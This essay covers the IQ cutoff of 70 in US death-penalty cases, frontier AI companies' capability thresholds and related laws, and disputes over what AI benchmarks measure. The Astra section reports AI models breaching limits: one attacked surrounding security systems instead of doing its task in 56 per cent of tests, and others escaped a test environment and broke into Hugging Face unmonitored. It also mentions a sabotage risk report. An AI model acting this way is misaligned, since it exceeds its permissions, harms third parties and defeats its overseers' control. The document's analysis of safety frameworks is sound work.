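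This comparison cannot extend beyond the end of the EMR category. Some children who would once have been in EMR classes may have stayed in ordinary ones, and others may have received a different label.

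## The IQ cut score of 70 in death penalty cases, 2002 to 2026

In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people with mental retardation, which doctors and courts now call intellectual disability. Prisoners facing execution have since had reason to seek the classification that parents in California and Chicago sued to stop schools from giving their children. Whether a prisoner has the condition depends partly on IQ, and a point or two has sometimes decided whether a court would look at any other evidence.

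### *Atkins v. Virginia*

In 1986 Georgia executed Jerome Bowden, although a psychologist chosen by the state had put his IQ at 65. After public protests, Georgia became the first state to ban the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. By 2002, 18 states with the death penalty had done so.

Daryl Atkins was on death row in Virginia for abducting, robbing and shooting an airman, Eric Nesbitt. He had scored 59 on a Wechsler intelligence test given by a psychologist for the defence. The state's expert gave him no intelligence test but thought he was of "average intelligence, at least". In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that executing people with intellectual disability is "cruel and unusual" punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. The majority argued that people who have trouble reasoning and controlling their impulses are less to blame for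 their crimes, and that the threat of execution is less likely to deter them. It added that such defendants may confess to crimes they did not commit and give their lawyers little help.

The justices cited clinical definitions with three parts: significantly subaverage intellectual functioning, significant limits in everyday skills such as communication and self-care (*adaptive functioning*), and onset before age 18. They left the states to work out how to identify the people concerned. In separate footnotes, they gave the upper limit of mild retardation as an IQ of "approximately 70" and the usual cutoff as "between 70 and 75 or lower".

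An IQ of 70 is two standard deviations below average, a statistical convention that was not derived from evidence about blame. Deciding from a score how much punishment a defendant deserves is a moral judgement that no criterion study can check. The Army could find out whether recruits who scored below 31 made adequate cooks, but a state that moves its line from 70 to 75 has no comparable way to learn which line was better.

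### *Hall v. Florida* and the strict line

Florida's supreme court read the state's law to require a prisoner to produce an IQ score of 70 or below before presenting any other evidence of disability. Kentucky and Virginia had similar laws. Freddie Lee Hall, on death row for a 1978 murder, had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years and scored between 60 and 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, leaving 71 as the lowest. His teachers had repeatedly described him as mentally retarded, and an earlier judge had found substantial evidence that he had been so all his life, but without a score of 70 or below, this evidence no longer counted.

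In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number". He noted that, because of measurement error, a score of 71 represents a range from about 66 to 76. The Court held that a defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present other evidence, including evidence about adaptive functioning. It did not decide whether Hall himself was disabled.

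Kennedy also argued that American society had rejected a strict IQ cutoff, since in 41 states a score of 71 would not automatically make a prisoner eligible for execution. His count included 19 states that had abolished or suspended the death penalty. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, left them out. Of the other 31 states, he counted 12 that allowed for measurement error, 10 that did not require this allowance and 9 with no clear position. Alito's count was fairer, because a state that executes nobody does not need to decide how to measure a prisoner's IQ.

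Alito's other main objection concerned the burden of proof. States may require a defendant to show that he is more likely than not intellectually disabled. Alito gave the example of a man who scores 74 on a test with a standard error of 2 points. The 95 per cent range, 70 to 78, includes the cutoff, but the chance that his typical score is 70 or lower is only about 2.5 per cent. This is a good reason not to treat a range that includes 70 as proof of disability. However, the majority used the range only to decide when a court must hear more evidence. A lenient rule makes sense at that stage, because the mistake to avoid is executing someone the Constitution protects.

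Bobby Moore scored 74 on an IQ test, with a range from 69 to 79, but Texas judges dismissed the lower part of the range because he might have been depressed or making little effort, according to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that the judges could not narrow the range in this way and had to consider his adaptive functioning. Two years later, the Court concluded that Moore was intellectually disabled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026).

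### Ageing norms and the Flynn effect

Allowing for measurement error does not correct for an outdated norm group. For most of the twentieth century, each generation answered more test questions correctly than the one before. Psychologists call this the *Flynn effect*, after James Flynn. Flynn (1999) described evidence from test manuals that Americans who scored 100 by the norms of their own time scored 108 by the norms of 1947, a gain of 8 points in 25 years.

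Old norms therefore flatter anyone who takes the test, as the military's faulty conversion flattered recruits in the late 1970s. The usual correction subtracts 0.3 points for each year since the publisher collected the norms. Suppose that a prisoner scored 73 in 2022 on the fourth edition of Wechsler's adult test, which has norms from 2007:

73 − 0.3 × 15 = 68.5

The correction takes him from above the line to below it. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends making it in such cases, according to Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*

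In 2003, Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci showed that new test norms could substantially change who counted as intellectually disabled. They studied nearly 9,000 pupils in nine American school systems between 1989 and 1995, when schools were replacing one version of Wechsler's children's test with the next. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* reported that children near 70 lost almost 6 points on average when they took the new version. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* describes a drop of about 5 points among children who had scored around 85, and a significant increase in diagnoses of intellectual disability. The new norms had lowered the scores of children who were no less able than before. In the years after each revision, scores gradually rose again, putting some children back above the cutoff. Ceci pointed out in Science Daily that some prisoners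 on death row might have qualified as disabled in childhood if their schools had used a newer test.

One objection to correcting an individual's score for the Flynn effect is that 0.3 points a year is only an average. Giangrande and colleagues analysed tests that twins in Louisville took between 1957 and 1999, and found that the effect varied from child to child. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because an IQ score compares a person with the population. The correction for a man tested in 2022 therefore depends on how much the population's performance has changed since 2007, whatever happened to him personally.

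More troubling, scores may have changed by different amounts at different levels of ability. The usual correction of 0.3 points a year fits Kanaya's results fairly well, since the two versions of the children's test came out 17 years apart, which predicts a difference of about 5 points. But Winter and colleagues cite a later study of more than 10,000 adolescents who took a test of visual puzzles. Scores rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those above 130 and fell by 4.9 points a decade among those below 70. If the same were true of adults on Wechsler's test, subtracting points from a low score would correct it in the wrong direction.

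The effect also seems to have slowed. In 2023, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both the fourth and fifth editions of the adult test, half in each order. Winter and colleagues calculated from the results that scores had risen by only 1.2 points a decade, and a separate study of 98 sixteen-year-olds gave the same figure. At that rate the prisoner's 73 becomes 71.2, which is above the line again. But a general sample of 186 people includes only a few with IQs near 70, so it can't settle the rate for them. Using the uncorrected score also assumes a rate, which is zero. A court would do better to consider the score under several plausible rates than to treat one rate as exact.

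### Joseph Smith's five scores

In 1997 Joseph Clifton Smith and another man robbed and killed Durk Van Dam in Alabama. A jury convicted Smith of murder, and the judge sentenced him to death. His school had classified him as "educable mentally retarded" in seventh grade, the category at issue in the California lawsuit. After *Atkins*, Alabama's supreme court required a prisoner to prove an IQ of 70 or below, significant deficits in adaptive behaviour, and onset before 18. Smith eventually had five IQ scores.

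| Test | Score | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| First school test | 75 | |
| Second school test | 74 | |
| Test for his sentencing, 1998 | 72 | 69–75 |
| Test by a defence expert for the federal court | 78 | 72–83 |
| Test by the state's expert, 2017 | 74 | 70–79 |

The ranges are not comparable because the one for the 72 covers one standard error (3 points) on either side, while the other two are 95 per cent ranges. A 95 per cent range for the 72 would be about 66 to 78. The figure of 69, which was central to much of the later argument, was therefore a fairly modest allowance for error in that one test.

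A state appeals court refused in 2008 to apply any margin of error to Smith's scores. At a later hearing before a federal judge, the state's psychologist testified that Smith's uneven results on different parts of the test suggested a learning disability, the same explanation that came out of the reassessment of the two Chicago children. He also said that Smith understood sentences at an 11th-grade level. Smith's experts put more weight on his poor schoolwork and his results on other cognitive tests. The judge called it a "close case", turned to evidence that Smith had struggled to live independently, and ruled in 2021 that he was intellectually disabled.

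The federal appeals court agreed in 2023, but its wording suggested that 69, the low end of the range for the lowest score, was enough to meet the IQ requirement. The Supreme Court asked it to clarify. The appeals court answered that it had taken a "holistic approach", considering all the scores together with the expert testimony. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the combined effect of several scores.

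### Ways to combine several scores

Smith's result depends on the method.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Mean | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Composite, assuming correlations of 0.85 between tests | about 73 |
| Overlap of the error ranges | starts at 72 or above |
| Lower end of the range for the lowest score | 69 |

Alabama's lawyer told the Court in December 2025 that states could reasonably use any of the first five. JURIST's *Hamm v. Smith* reports that Chief Justice John Roberts asked him about an imaginary prisoner with scores of 69, 68, 69, 69 and 75. When the lawyer suggested relying heavily on the 75, Roberts said that this might look "a little results-oriented".

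Alito later justified favouring high scores by writing that anxiety, lack of sleep and deliberate failure all lower a score, and he cited a psychiatrist who saw no reason why a test should overestimate anybody. But lucky guesses, practice and old norms can all raise a score, and Kennedy had listed the first two in *Hall*. Alito's argument also fits poorly with his own account of error ranges, which depends on scores forming a bell curve centred on a person's true IQ. If errors were mostly downward, the curve would be centred below it. The rule that the appeals court seemed to adopt in 2023 favours low scores instead. A prisoner who took enough tests could score below the cut-off by luck, as a recruit on the Army's preparatory course could score above the Army's.

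The mean and median avoid both problems. The composite uses more information, because it treats the five tests as parts of one long test. If every pair of tests has the correlation *r*, then for *n* IQ scores:

composite = 100 + (sum of scores − 100*n*) ÷ √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

Smith's scores add up to 373, which is 127 below the 500 points of an average person. With a correlation of 0.85:

100 − 127 ÷ √(5 + 20 × 0.85) = 100 − 127 ÷ 4.69 ≈ 72.9

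The composite is lower than the mean of 74.6 because few people do equally badly on five tests. Someone who scores 75 on one will usually do better on some of the others, so averages over five tests are closer to 100 than single scores are, with a standard deviation of about 14.1 points instead of 15. An average of 74.6 is therefore rarer than a single score of 74.6, and the composite is the single score that would be equally rare.

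The Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities told the Court that when a person's scores cluster far below 100, the true score is probably even lower, and it attributed this to regression to the mean. The conclusion is right if "lower" means lower than the average of the scores, but the explanation is wrong because regression to the mean pulls an estimate back towards 100. In Smith's case, regression would raise the composite by up to a point.

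Nobody had worked out the correlations between Smith's tests, so the 0.85 is an assumption. Winter and colleagues report correlations of 0.92 between the last two editions of Wechsler's adult test and 0.87 between the children's and adult tests, which would give composites of 73.7 and 73.2. People in those studies took both tests within about four months, whereas Smith took his over some 35 years, so a lower correlation is plausible for him. It would have to fall to about 0.65 for his composite to reach 70.

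Old norms could make a bigger difference. If the tests' norms were ten years old, on average, when Smith took them, the usual correction would take 15 points off his total and lower the composite to 69.7.

Alito proposed that a court could reject a claim if the composite's error range stayed above 70. If each of Smith's tests had a standard error of 3 points and there were no other source of error, the 95 per cent range around 72.9 would run from 70.1 to 75.7, and he would narrowly lose. But if differences between the tests also count as error, the range runs from about 67 to 78, and the court would have to hear more evidence. Even then, the kind of calculation Alito used in *Hall* would give only about a 15 per cent chance that Smith's IQ is 70 or lower. Without a correction for old norms, none of the standard ways of combining the scores makes it likely that his IQ is 70 or below.

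### The dismissal of 21 May 2026

The Court dismissed the case in a single sentence as "improvidently granted", meaning that the justices should not have agreed to hear it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court may do this when, for example, a case presents a legal question too abstractly. The ruling in Smith's favour therefore stands, and courts still have no national rule for combining scores.

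Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, defended the dismissal. All sides agreed that the Constitution prescribes no single formula. Alabama had never asked the lower courts to combine the scores, and none of the experts, including the state's own, had done so. Sotomayor could find no state that required combining them. She also thought the trial judge had followed *Hall*, *Moore* and clinical practice by interpreting all the scores and their error ranges alongside other evidence about the person.

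Alito would have told the lower courts to reconsider Smith's claim using a sound method, such as a composite, the median, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Justice Clarence Thomas joined his whole dissent. Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined most of it, but not the part that criticized the analysis of Smith's scores. In that part, Alito objected that the lower courts had shown only that Smith's IQ "could be" 70 or less, when Smith had to prove that it was. Thomas also wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins*. In his view, the Eighth Amendment concerns methods of punishment, and the common law had protected only people with far more severe disabilities, whose IQs the Court has put at around 25.

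On the test scores alone, Alito has the better argument. Sotomayor's position depends on intellectual functioning being broader than an IQ score, and most clinicians agree that it is. Schoolwork and other cognitive tests are reasonable evidence of how well a person thinks. Trouble with groceries or a bank account is less direct evidence. If it can prove low intelligence, that requirement adds little to the separate requirement of poor adaptive functioning. Alito had made this objection in *Hall*, and the majority did not really answer it.

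Clinical judgement also has a margin of error, though no one in the case quantified it. The lower courts acknowledged that the outcome depended largely on which expert the judge believed. Alito warned that without clear rules these cases would become battles between experts, and Sotomayor replied that one of his own three methods relies on an expert's judgement. Neither opinion gives a figure for how often psychologists who independently examine the same prisoner, with scores in the low 70s, reach the same diagnosis. If they usually agree, Sotomayor's approach is much easier to defend. If they often don't, a composite score with its error range would at least show the uncertainty.

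Smith's lawyers had found between 43 and 56 cases since *Hall* in which prisoners had more than one score. The next such case to reach the Court may raise not just the question of how to combine scores but the larger one of whether to overrule *Hall* and *Moore*, which the federal government asked the justices to do in its brief in Smith's case.

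## How capability tests became thresholds for frontier AI

In the death penalty cases, the courts argued about whether a prisoner's IQ was below a set number, 70. The companies that build the most capable AI models usually start instead by describing what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards, and they mostly leave open which test results would prove that it can. Such a description sets a *capability threshold*, a level of AI capability at which a company's framework or a law requires safeguards, review or delay. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, the companies run *capability evaluations*, which test what a model can do. *Dangerous-capability evaluations* test for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a weapon.

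### The company frameworks

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, credits the idea to METR, a research organization that tests AI models, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind became the third company to do so, in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's current version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with such policies, eight of which gave conditions for halting development.

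The early versions contained firm limits. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI committed to deploying only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards.

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research. The argument about competitors may well be right, but the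 change leaves the public with a weaker assurance about what Anthropic will do when a model crosses a threshold.

Each threshold starts from a *threat model*, an account of who might cause harm and how. For biological weapons, one worry is that a model could supply the expertise that people with only basic scientific training lack. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI compares this assistance with the tools available in 2021, so a model could cross the threshold even if it offered little more than the previous year's models.

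Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels" as levels of ability that could bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" if the company added no safeguards. The company sets them by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities the model would need. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 the company added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some of these areas to identify less extreme risks.

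None of the three definitions contains a test score. People have to decide what counts as "significantly", "meaningful" or "heightened".

### From test results to a judgement

OpenAI's framework sets out the most detailed procedure. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a level of performance set in advance that may mean the model has crossed a capability threshold. The biological tests cover five stages of creating a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can commission slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

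An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed. It considers the scores and uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development.

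A poor result may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's best performance. The prompting, tools and training they use to do this are called *elicitation*. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse dangerous requests, and treats the results as a lower bound on capability because someone may later find a better elicitation method. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff judge it still far from the critical level, they may change the threshold. That is reasonable if the alert was too sensitive, but it also lets the company weaken a warning after a model has triggered it.

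Anthropic used to specify more in advance. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold margin of scaling between the models it tested and a dangerous one, and for spending 1 per cent of computing power on elicitation. It dropped both requirements in October 2024, explaining that the science was too immature to say how large the margin should be and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic now has to argue from the evidence it has. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its page of policy updates that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

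This flexibility keeps a company from relying on an obsolete test, but it makes the company's decisions hard for outsiders to predict or check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that adopted the best practice of each competitor would have scored 54 per cent, so immature science can't explain all of the shortfall. The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

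### The biological safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, which it calls ASL-3. It had concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, as it had done for every earlier model, but it had not established that the model did cross it.

Fortune (2025) reported the next month that OpenAI expected some of its coming models to reach its High level for biology. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as having reached that level. OpenAI, too, lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

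Both companies had shifted the burden of proof. They added safeguards because they lacked good evidence that a model wasn't dangerous, without waiting for evidence that it was. This makes sense when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm. If a company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its model has the capability, safeguards are worth having as long as their drawbacks are less than a tenth as bad as the harm they would prevent if the model has it.

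Filters that block dangerous biology can also block legitimate research, so Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them. A "cannot rule out" rule is likely to work only once for each threshold. If tests can't show that one model falls below the threshold, they will rarely show it for a more capable successor. The threshold then stops distinguishing between models, and what matters is how good the safeguards are. Neither company delayed releasing its model until the uncertainty was resolved.

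### OpenAI's Astra: from threshold to release

The best-documented case so far is hacking. OpenAI worried that someone with a capable enough model could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. Its framework rates a model as Critical for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

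OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached it and presented some of the evidence.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI did not rely on this result because the material might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all made public between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra found a way to take over a computer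 when a hardened browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. However, the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples come only from browser software and an operating system, so OpenAI had to infer that the ability extends more widely. The inference was reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in common use. Classifying Astra too high would also have been a safer mistake than classifying it too low.

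The consequences were real but limited. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, began to monitor all of the model's tool use, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also tested the safeguards before release. In a set of attempts to trick the models into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. In simulated hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. It initially limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

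The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It could argue that it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and that it had specified stricter controls as soon as it suspected so. But OpenAI itself decided when the model had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were adequate, so the framework's strictest rule left it a great deal of discretion. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that it was still planning the revision on 18 August.

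Astra's test results were not the only reason for the delays. In July, OpenAI models in a hacking evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident contributed to a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring that adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

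### When AI automates AI research

Companies also set thresholds for models that could speed up AI research itself, because dangerous abilities might then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic's threshold has two alternative conditions. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second concerns the pace of progress. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of models by 9 in a year (3 times the computing power and 3 times the efficiency), doubling the pace would mean getting two years' progress in one:

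9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that AI, rather than more staff or chips, was largely responsible for the doubling. This requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without AI, which testing a model cannot provide. In July 2026 the company clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI was making research dramatically faster but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

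In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was getting harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required. As with the biological safeguards, Anthropic acted because it was uncertain, without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

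The classification still matters in one respect. Under the current policy, outsiders must review Anthropic's risk report if the company withholds important parts of it from the public and has concluded that a model crossed the research threshold. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also request a review. Without such a request, Anthropic's own interpretation of its evidence determines whether an outside review is required.

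### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government itself restricted two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's 12 June letter to Anthropic. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to provide them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly establish every user's nationality.

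The government did not publish the order. According to Anthropic, as reported in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, it cited "national security authorities". *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) mentions concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. That is a threat model, but it does not identify anything these two models could do that others could not. Without the order's text, the public can't tell whether the department relied on any test result, and outside experts have nothing specific to contest.

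Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked about the decision in July. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The department allowed a release to selected partners in late June and ended the controls on the 30th. The reason is unclear. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to extra safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that outsiders could not immediately tell which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

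Such evidence can be worth keeping secret, since a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities might help attackers. But OpenAI published a useful summary of its evidence on Astra less than three months later. A similar summary from the Commerce Department would have let outsiders judge whether its evidence justified cutting off every user of the two models for more than two weeks.

### What the law requires of tests

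Legislatures have mostly avoided making duties depend on test results. The main laws and the federal scheme use other triggers.

| Law or scheme | What triggers duties | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Testing by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | A published framework with capability thresholds, and summaries of risk assessments |
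| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | For developers of frontier models, annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| US pre-release access | The government's judgement; participation is officially voluntary | Government access before release |

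The EU figure creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure after considering other criteria, including benchmark results. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the EU presumption but not under California's law.

Computing power and revenue are easier to verify than a dangerous ability, and a developer usually knows both before testing starts. A model also can't lower either figure by doing badly on a test. But neither figure closely tracks danger. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning had produced new abilities with less training than before, so a fixed compute threshold may miss some capable models. A revenue threshold is an even less direct guide to danger, though it spares small companies the expense of compliance.

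These figures determine who has to test, but developers still largely decide what the results mean. Companies can show that they comply with the EU law by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Code can change what a company assesses. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. But the Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI lists it among the risk tiers in the separate framework it wrote for EU and California law.

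California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The threat of a fine makes public promises harder to abandon, but also gives companies a reason to promise less and use vaguer wording. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers. How much these audits add will depend on whether auditors examine the judgement that a model is below a threshold, or only whether the company followed its procedure.

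Federal rules are less settled. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* dates the executive order to 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. The public therefore can't tell which test results, if any, would lead officials to object to a model's release.

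OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes strengthening public institutions so that they can test models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in November that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published in October, was narrower. According to The Next Web, it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had added safeguards to Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out a danger, but a court applying the draft bill could not have blocked a model for that reason.

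## Disputes over what AI capability tests measure

Every capability threshold depends on a judgement of what a model can do, and most of the evidence comes from tests. Researchers disagree about what these tests measure, whether the results carry over to real use, whether capability fits on a single scale, and how far to trust a model's behaviour during a test. Problems with testing can make a model look more capable than it is or hide an ability it has.

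### What benchmarks measure

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78 per cent) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

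These percentages describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark may measure something well even if its makers never argued that it does. The reviewers' judgements were also fairly noisy. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But some weaknesses don't depend on fine judgements. Benchmarks that borrow questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand. A high score is weak evidence that a model could solve the same problems with awkward numbers.

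How much this matters depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can do textbook linear algebra exercises, because the techniques overlap, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They would keep the benchmark even if it fails to capture "reasoning", because it still supports the narrower claim. But most claims in company frameworks are broad, such as claims about whether a model could help a novice make a weapon.

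Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants researchers to set out how reasoning relates to other abilities before they write a reasoning test, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended in 1955, and then check whether scores follow that pattern. Freiesleben suggests taking the pattern from a leading theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is one of several broad abilities beneath a general factor. Researchers can check such a theory more easily on models than on people, because they can run one model on hundreds of tests. But abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in models. Freiesleben accepts this risk and argues that the technical meaning of "reasoning" should stay close to the human one because readers will understand the word that way anyway. This is a good reason to choose words carefully, but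 it doesn't make the human pattern more likely to fit models.

So far, AI benchmarks do not separate abilities very well. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and asked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in similar orders. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with one another. Benchmarks with the same question format also tended to agree more, and this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of measuring the same thing.

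BBQ, a test that developers often use to report social bias, shows how a test's label can mislead. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons carelessly. Ranking the models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, so a developer could raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning without reducing its prejudice.

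The overlap between reasoning and knowledge doesn't prove that they are the same thing in a model, because the sample ran from very small models to very large ones, and a large recent model usually beats a small old one at nearly everything. Height and vocabulary correlate among children of mixed ages for a similar reason. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general dimension. Still, their result means that a high reasoning score and a high knowledge score are not independent pieces of evidence about a model.

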